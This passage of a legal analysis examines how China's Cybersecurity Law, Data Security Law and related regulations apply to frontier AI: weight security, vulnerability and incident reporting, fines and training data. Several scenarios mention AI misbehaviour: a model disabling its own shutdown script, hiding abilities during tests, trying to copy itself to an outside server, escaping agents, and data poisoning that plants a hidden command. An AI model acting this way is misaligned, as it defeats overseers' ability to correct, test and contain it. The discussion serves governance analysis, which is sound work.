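The CAC and its partner agencies have issued several relevant rules since Article 20 took effect, and some of them show how the agencies justify new duties. The clearest case is the interim measures on AI companions, which five agencies issued on 10 April 2026. The measures cover services that imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. In the Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), Article 1 of the measures cites the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the regulations on protecting minors online, without specifying any articles.

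A citation in this form can't show whether the agencies relied on Article 20. The 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI also cited the Cybersecurity Law, more than two years before that law had an article on AI, so the CAC evidently didn't need one to regulate AI services. The CAC cited the law again in its draft of the companion measures, published on 27 December 2025, five days before the amendment took effect.

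The measures on assessing risks to network data, issued in June 2026, cover a subject close to the wording of Article 20. They require those who handle important data to carry out a risk assessment every year. But according to Legal Daily's report *三部门联合公布《网络数据安全风险评估办法》* (2026), a CAC official explaining the measures' basis named the Data Security Law and the State Council's regulations on network data. The Data Security Law already requires handlers of important data to assess their risks regularly, so it gave the agencies a much firmer basis than Article 20's general promise to strengthen risk assessment.

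None of these texts names Article 20 as its basis. This is only weak evidence that the agencies think the article gives them no power, since Chinese departmental rules usually cite whole laws in their opening article. A rule whose requirements went beyond anything in the older laws would be a better test. The companion measures do not provide that test, because they rest on several other laws and address emotional dependence rather than dangerous capabilities.

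Article 20 may have more influence on texts of higher rank. In July 2026 the CAC asked for comments on a new draft of the Internet Information Services Measures, which are an administrative regulation despite their name. According to the CAC's notice (2026), the drafters revised the text in light of the amended Cybersecurity Law, other laws and public comments. Article 1 of the draft again cites the Cybersecurity Law as a whole. The State Council can impose duties on companies by administrative regulation even if Article 20 does not contain them, so for such regulations the article would mainly support the argument that the legislature wants closer supervision of AI.

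## The Cybersecurity Law's duties on network operators and product providers

Most of the enforceable duties in the Cybersecurity Law date from 2016, before the law had an article on AI, and the 2025 amendment changed the fines much more than the duties. The duties bind frontier developers because a company that trains and serves large models operates networks. But they mostly protect networks and data, so they help against capability risk only where a model endangers one of the two.

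### Which AI risks count as cybersecurity risks

A computer cluster used to train models is a network under Article 76 even if the public has no access to it. A network operator's duties therefore begin before a model is released, and they also apply to a model that only the developer's staff use. "Network data" covers any electronic data that a network stores, processes or generates, including model weights, test results and the logs of an agent's actions.

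The definition of cybersecurity is more restrictive, since the law's main duties do not cover risks that affect neither the running of networks nor their data. An agent breaking into another company's servers is clearly covered, because the victim suffers an intrusion whether a person or a model chose the target.

A model that disables its own shutdown script is a less obvious case. The regulator could argue that the script is data on the developer's network, and that a model that rewrites it without permission damages the data's integrity. The developer could answer that the servers ran normally and that no outsider was involved. The regulator probably has the better argument, because the definition lists accidents as well as attacks and so doesn't require an outside attacker.

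A model that hides its abilities during a test does not change the network or its data, so this behavior is hard to describe as a cybersecurity problem.

### Article 23 and the security of model weights

Article 23 requires every network operator to have internal security rules and a person responsible for them. Operators must also take technical measures against viruses, attacks and intrusions, back up important data, and use measures such as encryption. They must record how the network is running and any security incidents, and keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

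The protection a network needs depends on its rank in the ranked protection system. According to a translator's note in the English edition of the law, the system has five ranks, based on the damage a successful attack could do. Rank 1 covers networks where an attack would harm only the interests of individuals and organisations. Rank 3 covers networks where an attack would threaten national security or severely threaten social order and the public interest, and rank 5 covers networks where an attack would pose an exceptionally severe threat to national security.

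This gives regulators a way to take dangerous capabilities into account. If thieves could use a model's weights to attack power grids, the theft would threaten national security, and the network holding the weights would seem to belong at rank 3 or above. But Article 23 does not require officials to reason this way, and they might rank an AI company mainly by the importance of its service and the sensitivity of its users' data.

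The logging duty helps somewhat in controlling AI agents, because investigators need records to work out what an agent did. But an operator can comply by recording the state of its network and its security incidents, without recording each step an agent takes or giving anyone the means to block a step.

Article 23 doesn't restrict a company's decision to publish its own model's weights, because deliberate publication is neither a leak nor a theft.

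### Article 24 and flaws in products

Article 24 binds providers of network products and services. The law doesn't define "network product", but the 2021 rules on vulnerabilities apply the term to hardware and software. A published set of weights is probably a software product, although a developer could object that weights are only numbers and do nothing until other software runs them. The classification matters because Article 24 is one of the few provisions that could still apply to an open-weight model after its release.

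When providers discover "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" in a product, they must immediately take remedial measures, inform users and report to the authorities. They must not install malicious programs and must maintain the product's security for the period set by the rules or their contracts.

A broad reading of "other risks" would make this a duty to report dangerous capabilities. A developer that found its model could help someone make a nerve agent would have discovered a risk in its product. It would then have to fix the model and tell the government.

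A narrower reading is more likely to prevail. *Cybersecurity 2026*, by Yin, Deng and colleagues at the Chinese law firm Fangda Partners (2026), describes the duty as covering "risks such as security defects or vulnerabilities", which suggests that the other risks must be of a similar kind. The law's definition of cybersecurity also supports this reading. Article 24 would then cover an agent that attackers can take over with hidden instructions, but probably not a model whose only flaw is that it contains dangerous biological knowledge.

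Even the broad reading would leave a large gap, because the duty begins when the provider discovers a risk, and a developer that never tests for dangerous capabilities may never discover one. The remedy is also weak for open-weight models, because users can keep running the copies they downloaded after a safer version is released, and the developer may not know which users to inform.

#### Mandatory standards

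Article 24 begins by requiring network products and services to meet the mandatory requirements of national standards. This looks like an easy way to give a technical standard legal force, with the law's fines behind it. But Article 62, which sets the fines for breaches of Article 24, punishes only three acts:

- installing malicious programs;
- failing to fix a flaw immediately, or to inform users and report it promptly;
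- ending security maintenance without authorisation.

Article 62 does not list breach of a mandatory standard among the violations punishable by a fine. If China adopted a mandatory standard on testing for dangerous capabilities, a developer that ignored it would violate Article 24 but could not be fined under Article 62 for that alone.

An agency could get around this by calling the breach a security defect that the developer had failed to fix. That argument would work fairly well for a standard on encrypting weights, where non-compliance leaves an actual weakness, but badly for one on test reports, because a missing report isn't a flaw in the product. Where the argument fails, the agency would need another statute.

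Article 63 provides penalties, including suspension of business and loss of licences, for products that fail security certification or testing against mandatory standards, but it covers only the key network equipment and specialised security products under Article 25. The closest standard for generative AI is, for now, only recommended. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), an English translation of that standard, includes a note that the stricter measures may be hard to enforce, given the fierce competition between Chinese AI companies and how quickly they release new models.

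### The 2021 rules on reporting vulnerabilities

The industry ministry (MIIT), the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security set detailed rules for vulnerability reporting in joint provisions that took effect on 1 September 2021. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) summarises the duties. A product provider must keep a channel open for reports of flaws, check any suspected flaw, assess how much damage it could do, and organise a repair. It must report the flaw to an MIIT platform within two days and warn downstream users who need to take action themselves.

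According to SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, the vulnerability report must identify the product and version and describe the flaw's technical characteristics, potential harm and range of impact. Yin and colleagues apply the two-day deadline to network operators as well, while Duan and Xie list it only for product providers and say operators must verify and repair the flaws in their own systems. The difference is small for a frontier developer, which is usually both an operator and a provider.

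It is unclear which failures of an AI model count as vulnerabilities. The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* describes the rules as covering weaknesses or flaws in software, hardware or organisational processes. A weakness that lets users bypass a model's safeguards could be a software flaw. A model's knowledge of chemistry is harder to call a flaw, because the developer may have deliberately trained the model on chemistry.

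Recent official warnings suggest a fairly wide view of the security risks from AI agents. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) reports that China's national computer emergency team responded by warning that OpenClaw might misunderstand its user and delete emails or core production data. It also reports that MIIT's vulnerability database warned that the agent's autonomous decisions and ability to call on outside resources could lead to unauthorised operations. On 2 April, a separate national database reported a surge in AI-related vulnerabilities over ten days, according to Trivium China's *China's vulnerability database flags surge in AI security flaws* (2026).

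So officials already use the language of vulnerabilities to discuss some kinds of loss of control. But a warning to users is not a finding that a developer broke Article 24. The OpenClaw warnings also concerned everyday accidents and hijacking.

The 2021 rules could also hinder safety research. People who discover vulnerabilities normally must not publish them until the provider has taken measures to fix them, and must not give undisclosed details to anyone overseas except the provider. A Chinese researcher who found a way to make a Kimi model resist shutdown could tell Moonshot, the model's developer, but could not privately tell the British AI Security Institute if the finding counted as a vulnerability.

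The State Council's regulations on network data, a higher-ranking text in force since 1 January 2025, set a tighter deadline for the most serious cases. According to Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures* (2025), companies that process network data must report a risk in a network product or service within 24 hours if it threatens national security or the public interest, even if the danger hasn't materialised. This makes the regulations the most promising existing text for reports of dangerous capabilities, although Latham & Watkins' examples of such risks are again security defects and vulnerabilities.

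### Article 29 and hacking tools

Article 29 forbids anyone, not only network operators, from breaking into other people's networks, disrupting them or stealing their data. It also forbids supplying programs or tools "specifically used" for such activities. This second ban probably doesn't cover a general-purpose model that writes good attack code, since the model has many other uses. It would apply much more clearly to a version trained to break into networks and sold to hackers.

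Article 29 also covers people who know that others are endangering cybersecurity and still give them technical support. This provision may matter more for frontier developers. If a company's monitoring shows that a customer is using its model to attack a hospital, and the company keeps serving that customer, it is knowingly helping. But the article doesn't require the company to monitor its customers, so a developer that monitors less is less likely to know enough for the provision to apply.

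Chinese institutions can measure this kind of danger. Zhang and colleagues cite a November 2025 report in which the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, evaluated fifteen code-generation models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two high-risk. The institute was concerned, among other things, about how often the models let non-professionals produce complete attack code. Such a result has little legal effect under Article 29, because a model can be very useful to attackers without being made specifically for them.

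It is also unclear who has violated Article 29 when an agent intrudes into a network on its own initiative. Punishing the developer would require treating the intrusion as the developer's activity. That seems reasonable if the developer told the agent to probe outside systems, but much less reasonable if the agent escaped despite sensible precautions.

### Article 27 and incident reports

Article 27, which requires emergency plans and incident reports, comes closest to one of the five safety duties. The CAC detailed the reporting in measures it issued on 11 September 2025, which took effect on 1 November. In the CAC's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), a press Q&A, an official said the measures set specific requirements for the reporting duty already in the Cybersecurity Law. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) likewise finds that the primary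 duties are in the laws and related regulations.

If an incident affects critical information infrastructure, the operator has one hour to report it to the police and to the department that protects that infrastructure. Central Party and government bodies have two hours. Everyone else, which would normally include a frontier developer, has four hours to report to the provincial branch of the CAC. Latham & Watkins expects these periods to start when the operator becomes aware of the incident. By comparison, Zhang and colleagues note that California gives large frontier developers 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that New York's new law will allow 72 hours for safety incidents.

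An operator that doesn't yet know the cause can send the basic facts first. Translations and commentaries differ on the deadline for the rest. CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* gives 24 hours, but *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, by the lawyer Samuel Yang (2025), translates the official reporting form as allowing 72 hours after the first report. Inside Privacy (2025), a blog by the law firm Covington, also gives 72 hours, so that figure is probably right. The operator must submit a full analysis of the causes, harm and lessons within 30 days of the end of the incident.

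An annex sorts incidents into four levels. Meeting any one threshold is enough to put an incident at that level. The annex has many more criteria than these:

| Level | Personal data leaked (people affected) | Direct economic loss | Complete interruption of critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | Over 100 million | Over RMB 100 million | Over 6 hours |
| Major | Over 10 million | Over RMB 20 million | Over 1 hour |
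| Relatively major | Over 1 million | Over RMB 5 million | Over 10 minutes |
| General | Below the thresholds above | Below the thresholds above | Below the thresholds above |

Lawyers also disagree about whether operators must report general incidents. Latham & Watkins think they must, but according to Inside Privacy, the duty begins at the relatively major level. CBL Translations' version of the measures limits the duty to the top three levels, and Yang found that the official website offers only those three options. The text and the website make the narrower reading more likely, though Yang suggests that cautious companies should report general incidents until the CAC clarifies the point.

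For AI, the definition of an incident matters more than the thresholds. An incident must harm a network, an information system, or its data or business applications, and also negatively affect the country, society or the economy. The cause can be a software defect or human error, so the absence of an attack wouldn't excuse a developer from reporting. An AI agent that shut down a regional power network by mistake would clearly qualify.

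A theft of frontier weights would probably qualify too, but the developer would have to work out its level. The model may have cost far more than RMB 100 million to train, but the developer would still have its own copy, so the direct loss is debatable. Officials could instead rely on the threat to national security, which is also a criterion in the annex.

The measures don't cover near misses. If a model tries to copy itself to an outside server during a test and the firewall stops it, nothing has been harmed, so there is no incident to report, although safety researchers would very much want the regulator to know. The measures may not cover incidents abroad either. Inside Privacy reads them as limited to incidents within China's borders, and on that reading Moonshot did not have to report Kimi K3's behaviour in the British institute's sandbox under the measures.

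### TC260's guide to AI incidents

TC260 has published a separate guide for generative AI services. China Law & Practice's *Guidelines for Responding to Security Emergencies in Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) gives its date of issue as 15 September 2025, and TC260 released it a week later. As a practice guide, it creates no penalties.

The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Companies grade an incident by the importance of the affected services and data, the business losses, and the harm to society. The guide and the CAC's measures use the same names for the four severity levels, and both draw on the recommended standard GB/T 20986-2023.

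AI Safety in China gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of level 1 (particularly major), and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of level 2 (major). Level 3 is for significant incidents and level 4 for general ones.

The guide is more detailed than the law about what a provider should do. It covers:

- preparation, with response teams, drills and a regularly updated library of tests;
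- monitoring of the model's inputs, outputs and parameters in real time, with automatic alerts;
- response, which can mean suspending the service or retraining the model, as well as reporting to regulators;
- review of the incident afterwards, and updates to the plans.

These four phases come from China's system for natural disasters and epidemics. Zhang and colleagues point out that the national emergency plan of February 2025 already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. They see the guide as a foundation for work on catastrophic risk, but they acknowledge that China's current rules mainly address content and ordinary security harms.

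The guide has little on frontier risks. It classifies a model sharing hacking techniques as a content incident. AI Safety in China found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks and none to loss of control or other dangerous misuse. A provider planning for an escaped agent could still use the guide's alert and suspension procedures, but would have to write the scenario itself.

Following the guide doesn't settle whether a company has met its legal duty to report. Misinformation from a chatbot could be a level 1 incident under the guide even if every network involved worked normally. The CAC's measures set thresholds for the spread of harmful information, but according to Yang, these apply to Party and government systems and major news websites.

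### Critical information infrastructure

Operators of critical information infrastructure have much heavier duties under Articles 33 to 41. They must have a dedicated security body, run background checks on people in key posts, and hold regular emergency drills. They must also test the security of their networks every year and send the results to the authorities. The CAC can organise spot checks.

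The background checks would be valuable for a frontier developer because an employee with access could copy the weights. The yearly test examines the network and its weaknesses, so officials would learn from it whether an intruder could reach the model, but not what the model could help the intruder do.

The authorities decide which companies count as operators of critical information infrastructure. The State Council's 2021 regulations on protecting this infrastructure (*关键信息基础设施安全保护条例*) cover sectors such as energy, finance, public communications and information services, and the defence industry, as well as other important systems whose destruction, failure or data leaks could severely endanger national security, people's livelihoods or the public interest. A leading AI company could fit that description, either because hospitals and banks depend on its models or because the theft of its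 weights would be so dangerous. The authorities could therefore tighten weight security by designating such a company, without new legislation.

These rules can also affect developers that supply infrastructure operators. Article 37 requires an operator to go through a security review when it buys a network product or service that may affect national security. An operator that skips the review, or uses a product that failed it, faces a fine of one to ten times the purchase price. Linklaters (2025) gives the example of the American chipmaker Micron, which reportedly failed a review in 2023, so these operators cannot buy its products. A review of an AI agent for power stations could well consider whether the operator can switch the agent off. But the review would concern particular purchases, and failing it would not prevent the developer from offering the same agent to everyone else.

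### Interviews and emergency orders

The interview power in Article 58 is more flexible than any of these duties because officials can use it before any harm occurs. It carries no fine, but it works well with other articles. If officials tell a developer to fix its poor protection of model weights and the developer refuses, it faces a higher fine for refusing to correct a breach of Article 23. If they tell the developer to delay a release because of the information the model can provide about viruses, the developer may not have breached any other article.

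Under Article 57, the authorities investigate an incident after it occurs and require network operators to stop the harm from spreading. Under Article 60, they may temporarily restrict network communications in a particular region to protect national security or deal with a major emergency, if the State Council decides on or approves the restriction. This might slow down an agent that was copying itself from server to server, but it would also cut off everyone else in the region.

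### Fines and other penalties

| Penalty article | Conduct | Fine on a company | Other sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | Network operator breaches Article 23 or 27 | RMB 10,000–50,000 possible at once; RMB 50,000–500,000 after refusal to correct or harm; RMB 500,000–2 million for severe consequences; RMB 2–10 million for exceptionally severe ones | Order to correct; warning |
| 62 | Provider installs malicious programs, fails to fix or report flaws, or ends maintenance early | None at first; RMB 50,000–500,000 after refusal or harm; then as under Article 61, except for ending maintenance | Order to correct; warning |
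| 66 | Anyone intrudes into networks, supplies hacking tools or knowingly helps | RMB 100,000–1 million | Confiscation of illegal gains; detention of individuals for up to 15 days; bans on certain jobs |
| 69 | Network operator fails to stop, delete, record or report prohibited information | RMB 50,000–500,000 possible at once; RMB 500,000–2 million after refusal or in serious circumstances; RMB 2–10 million for exceptionally severe effects | Order to correct; warning; notice of criticism; in the graver cases, suspension of business, closure of websites or apps, and loss of licences |

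Managers and other staff who are directly responsible can also face fines, which reach RMB 1 million in the worst cases.

The non-financial penalties are clearly harsher for failures of content control than for failures of security. A company that refuses to delete prohibited posts can lose its operating licence under Article 69. Under Articles 61 and 62, a company whose carelessness lets a foreign government steal a frontier model faces only a correction order, a warning and a fine. Neither article allows the authorities to suspend the business as a punishment, though a correction order might force the developer to take a model offline for a while if it can't fix the flaw with the service running.

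Article 69 would work poorly as a rule on dangerous capabilities. It enforces Article 49, which covers information that users publish, and Article 52, under which officials order operators to stop transmitting prohibited information. These articles clearly apply when a user posts a chatbot's bomb recipe on a public forum. It is less clear whether they apply when the chatbot gives the recipe privately to a single user, and they don't cover a model that could write the recipe but hasn't.

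Article 61's maximum fine of RMB 10 million seems to apply to ordinary developers, but this is not certain. DLA Piper (2025) limits that maximum to operators of critical infrastructure and puts the ceiling for other companies at RMB 2 million. This reading may come from the law's example of exceptionally severe consequences, which is critical infrastructure losing its primary functions. But the paragraph with the highest fines applies to both kinds of operator, and the loss of functions is only an example. An ordinary developer whose agent disabled a power grid would therefore seem to face a fine of up to RMB 10 million.

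Before 2026, an ordinary network operator could be fined for poor security only if it refused to correct the problem or if harm resulted. Under the old text, the Beijing police's penalty benchmark, *违反《中华人民共和国网络安全法》处罚裁量基准*, prescribed only an order and a warning where no harm had occurred, and listed the theft of network data among the consequences that justified a fine. Under the new Article 61, officials can fine a developer for protecting its weights badly even if nobody has stolen them. The maximum fine at that stage is RMB 50,000 (about $7,400), so the change is mostly symbolic for a frontier developer.

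#### Leniency

Article 73, new in 2025, refers officials to the grounds for leniency in the Administrative Penalty Law. According to DLA Piper, the CAC should reduce a penalty if the violator removes or limits the harm, cooperates with the investigation, or discloses a violation that regulators didn't know about. It may waive the penalty for a first violation that causes minor harm and is promptly corrected. Under the incident-reporting measures, operators that took reasonable precautions, followed their emergency plans, limited the damage and reported on time may receive a lighter penalty or none. Operators whose late or false reports lead to serious harm face heavier penalties.

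These rules should make developers somewhat more willing to report, although a company with a well-hidden problem could still keep quiet. They also give little incentive to a developer that discovers a dangerous capability before anything has gone wrong, because if the discovery isn't a violation, there is no penalty to reduce, and a voluntary report might only attract official attention.

#### Reach abroad

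The law's ordinary duties apply to networks within mainland China. A Chinese developer that trains a model in a foreign data centre and stores the weights there could therefore argue that Article 23 doesn't cover that copy of the weights.

Article 77 makes organisations and individuals outside mainland China liable for activities that endanger the country's cybersecurity. If the consequences are severe, the police and other departments may freeze their assets or impose other sanctions. Until 2026 the article covered only harm to critical information infrastructure. A foreign company whose AI agents broke into a Chinese bank or university could now be held liable, though it might dispute that an agent's unplanned escape was an "activity" of the company. Article 77 doesn't require foreign developers to test their models or to report dangerous ones to the CAC.

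## The Data Security Law applied to training data and model weights

The Data Security Law, in force since 1 September 2021, protects data itself, whereas the Cybersecurity Law protects model weights mainly because they are stored on a network. The Data Security Law's stricter duties depend on how much harm the data could do in the wrong hands. On paper, this makes it a more promising basis for rules on capability risk.

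### Definitions and grades

Article 3 defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form" (DigiChina translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). Handling data includes collecting, storing, using, processing, transmitting, providing and disclosing it. A developer therefore handles data when it scrapes the web for text, trains on that text, runs the finished model or publishes the weights.

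The same article defines data as secure when they are effectively protected and lawfully used, and when their holder can keep them that way. The Cybersecurity Law mentions illegal use only in a list of things that disrupt networks. Because the Data Security Law makes lawful use part of its basic definition, a regulator has more room to argue about what people do with a model.

Article 21 grades data by their importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that would follow if someone altered, destroyed, leaked, or illegally obtained or used them. The law names two special grades, important data and core data, and everything else is general data.

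The State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations (*网络数据安全管理条例*, 2024), an administrative regulation in force since 1 January 2025, define important data, a term the law leaves undefined. Article 62 covers data that belong to a specific field, group or region, or reach a certain precision and scale, if their misuse, loss or leak could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability, or public health and safety. The law itself defines core data as data that bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests.

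These definitions overlap considerably. Ding (2024) argues in *The Making of Data Security Law in China* that the law still needs clear and uniform core categories of data. In practice, much depends on catalogues that regions and ministries draw up under a national coordination body. Companies must identify and declare their important data, and the authorities then notify them or announce publicly which data qualifies.

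| Grade | Main duties of the company | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| General | Security management system, staff training and technical protection; monitoring of risks; repair of flaws; incident reports | RMB 2 million |
| Important | The above, plus a security officer and a security body; a risk assessment every year and before sharing the data; an official assessment before sending them abroad | RMB 2 million, or RMB 10 million for serious cases of illegal export |
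| Core | A stricter system, with details in separate state provisions | RMB 10 million if the breach endangers sovereignty, security or development interests |

The Regulations extend several of the duties in the second row to anyone who handles the personal information of more than 10 million people, so a company with a popular chatbot may have those duties whatever the grade of its weights. A company above that threshold must appoint a security officer from its senior management, who has the right to report directly to the authorities. This could be a useful way to report problems with a model, although the officer's remit is data security.

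### Protection, repair and assessment

Article 27 of the Data Security Law requires every data handler to have a security management system and to take technical measures, building on the ranked protection system that also applies under the Cybersecurity Law. These duties largely repeat the Cybersecurity Law's duties for preventing the theft of weights, but the penalties differ.

Under Article 45, a company that breaches Article 27, 29 or 30 can immediately be fined RMB 50,000 to 500,000. If it refuses to correct the breach, or the consequences are serious, the fine rises to between RMB 500,000 and 2 million, and officials can also suspend its business or revoke its licence. The Cybersecurity Law sets a higher maximum fine for poor network security but does not allow suspension, which a frontier developer would probably fear more than the larger fine.

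The maximum fine of RMB 10 million applies only to violations involving core data and to the illegal export of important data. Readers who rely on DigiChina's English translation may miss the second case, because its Article 46 omits the tier for serious circumstances that appears in the official Chinese text.

Article 29 requires handlers to monitor risks, to act immediately when they find security defects or vulnerabilities, and to report incidents to the authorities. (The Chinese word for vulnerabilities, *loudong*, means weaknesses that could lead to a leak, though DigiChina translates it as "leaks".) If a model copied its own weights to an outside server, the developer would have to report the leak. The developer would not have to report a blocked attempt, under either Article 29 or the CAC's incident-reporting measures, but would have to repair the weakness that let the model try.

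Article 30 and the Regulations together require a yearly risk assessment for important data. The assessment report covers the kinds and quantity of data, where the company stores them, how it protects them and what incidents it has had. The Regulations expressly exclude the content of the data. So even if officials classed a model's weights as important data, the yearly report would cover how the company stores and protects them, but not what the model can do.

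### Article 28 and the national security review

Article 28 contains the broadest duty in the law. Data handling and research on new data technologies must benefit economic and social development, improve people's well-being, and conform to social morals and ethics. A model that helps people make nerve agents does not improve people's well-being, and the article applies during training, long before release.

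The Data Security Law sets no fine for violating Article 28. Article 45 cites Articles 27 and 29 but not 28, and no other penalty article mentions it. Someone harmed by a violation could sue under Article 52, and officials can summon a company under Article 44 if its data handling carries a relatively large security risk. Neither article specifies which tests a developer should run or which results should stop a project.

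The State Council could make Article 28 more precise by regulation, without an amendment to the law. It has already supplemented Article 24 this way. That article creates a national security review for data handling that affects or may affect national security, but the law sets no penalty for avoiding the review. Article 56 of the Regulations added one, with fines of up to RMB 10 million and suspension of business. The State Council did not do the same for Article 28, which has no counterpart in the Regulations.

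The legislature looks less likely to amend the Data Security Law for now. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), its legislative plan for the year, doesn't include the law among those due for revision. It lists legislation on the healthy development of AI among the projects still in preparation.

The security review under Article 24 applies to data of any grade. Disclosure is a form of data handling, so officials could review a plan to publish model weights, and their decision would be final. Article 24 is probably the best basis in the Data Security Law for blocking a particular release.

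The review would work less well as a standing duty on all developers. The Regulations require a review "in accordance with relevant state provisions", and the existing procedure, the 2022 Cybersecurity Review Measures, covers data handling by online platform operators. That term fits a company with a popular chatbot better than a laboratory that only publishes model weights. There is also no threshold for how dangerous a model must be to need a review.

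### Training data

Article 19 of the Regulations is the only provision in either text that mentions generative AI. It requires providers of generative AI services to strengthen the security management of their training data and its handling, and to take effective measures against network data security risks. Under Article 55, officials order a provider in breach to correct the violation, issue a warning and confiscate any illegal gains. If the provider refuses to correct the violation, or the circumstances are serious, officials can impose a fine of up to RMB 1 million, suspend the business or revoke its licence.

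The clearest case is data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a training set by adding documents meant to give the model a hidden behaviour, such as obeying an outsider's secret command. Article 19 also covers the theft of a sensitive dataset, such as laboratory results on viruses.

It is much less clear that Article 19 requires developers to exclude dangerous material from training data. Article 19 is about risks to data, and a developer can keep a collection of virology papers secure and still train a model on it. The AI Safety Governance Framework recommends excluding data on weapons of mass destruction, but it is only guidance.

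Chinese standards, however, treat the choice of training material as part of security. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* is a translation of a draft national standard, which China finalised in April 2025. According to CSET, the draft's idea of safety and security includes physical safety, the prevention of disinformation, and censorship of criticism of Party rule. CSET notes that the final standard on generative AI services adds procedures to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training sets unless the developer has permission. An inspector used to these standards might consider it normal to ask about weapons data too. A developer could still answer that the standards are only recommended and that Article 19 doesn't mention them.

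The article also has a gap in its coverage of frontier AI. It binds providers of generative AI services, so a company that trained a model and published the weights without running a service could argue that the article does not apply to it. The 2023 Interim Measures have their own rules on training data.

Article 18 of the Regulations may prove more useful for regulating AI agents than for regulating training. It requires anyone who uses automated tools to access or collect network data to assess the effect on network services, and it prohibits them from breaking into other people's networks or interfering with their services. The drafters presumably had web crawlers in mind, but an agent that browses websites and downloads files is also an automated tool, and the fine of up to RMB 1 million applies here as well. For agents that collect data, this comes fairly close to a duty to consider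 what an agent might do to other people's systems before deploying it.

### Whether weights are data

Model weights easily fit Article 3's definition of data, because they record what a model learned in training. Liao Huijiao (2026), in *论作为独立财产保护的人工智能模型参数*, calls a model's parameters (its weights and a related set of numbers) a "machine knowledge carrier" and notes that their owners can store, copy, transfer and trade them as files.

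Liao also offers the best support for the opposing view, that the Data Security Law does not cover weights. People can't read weights, which have value only because they change how a machine behaves when it loads them, and Liao treats them as distinct from the raw data they came from. Similarly, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *从代码开源到权重开放*, describe a shift from program code with fixed logic to matrices of parameters that represent probabilities. A developer could argue from this that weights are closer to a machine part than to a record, and that the law was meant for records about people, places and companies.

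That argument seems weak. Article 3 does not require that a person be able to read the record, and an encrypted file is surely still data. The Regulations are narrower, covering only electronic data that networks process or generate, but that includes weights. Moreover, Liao is writing about who should own weights. Weights could deserve their own kind of property right and still be subject to the Data Security Law.

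Case law doesn't settle the point. *China's Unprecedented Judicial Recognition of AI Model Structures and Parameters* (Wu, 2025) discusses the first Chinese case on the subject, in which a competitor had used the model behind a Douyin filter that turns people into cartoon characters. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court protected the model under the general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. Liao criticizes the court for never deciding what parameters are in law, and notes that the examples it listed, such as the size of a convolution kernel, were settings that engineers choose before training. The judgment therefore gives little guidance on weights and doesn't address the duty to guard them.

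### Whether weights could be important data

Classification as important data matters more, because the stricter duties depend on it. The definition in the Regulations fits dangerous models well, since it covers data that could cause harm, including to public health, if someone illegally obtained or used it. Weights that would help a thief attack power grids or spread a disease seem to qualify, and they are clearly large enough.

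The main obstacle is the word "directly", because stolen weights harm nobody until somebody runs the model and acts on the results. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the threat depends as much on the user's skills, resources and motives as on the model. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) cites an engineer at the Chinese developer Zhipu who said that most people lack the computing power to run such models on a threatening scale, and that the United States already has stronger ones. Still, the Regulations require only that the data *may* directly endanger one of the listed interests. The objection also weakens as models do more of the work themselves.

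Beijing's free trade zone issued a list in 2024 of data that need official clearance before they go abroad. According to Han Kun's *千山叠璋，百川赴海* (2024), the list covered five sectors, and the heading for the AI sector was "AI training data". That heading describes what goes into a model, which suggests that the drafters weren't thinking mainly about model weights.

The entries for the car industry give more support for counting weights as important data. The 2024 edition includes data for controlling vehicles remotely, so important data can include data that operate a machine as well as facts about the world. The Beijing municipal government's *数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* (2025) adds data that could reveal sensitive geographical information when combined and analysed. The same reasoning might cover a model that was trained on street footage of military sites and can reveal their locations. But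 it depends on sensitive training data surviving inside the model, so it wouldn't cover a model that worked out something dangerous from harmless textbooks.

The releases officials have allowed are probably better evidence of how they classify weights than the wording of the lists. Moonshot uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3 to the American platform Hugging Face on 27 July 2026. Webster infers that officials did not see the open release of Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 or GLM 5.2 as an unacceptable risk. If they had classed those weights as important data, it would be hard to explain why they allowed the releases. For now it seems safest to treat frontier weights as general data that the authorities could move up a grade by notifying a company or adding them to a catalogue.

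### Theft, transfer abroad and open release

If thieves copy a developer's weights, the duties in Articles 27 and 29 apply whatever grade the weights have been given. If the weights were reclassified as important data, the developer would also have to carry out the yearly assessment and, for kinds and quantities of data that the authorities specify, run background checks on people in key posts.

The Data Security Law is less specific about people who steal data. Article 32 forbids the theft, but Article 51 leaves the punishment to other laws. Developers can also rely on trade secret law, which Han Kun's *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* (2026) describes as an important way to protect core AI assets, because patents and copyright cover algorithms and datasets poorly. Trade secret law lets a developer pursue the thief but doesn't oblige the developer to protect its secrets, although one that fails to do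 so may lose its claim. In July 2026, RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials were considering whether to treat the theft or leak of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

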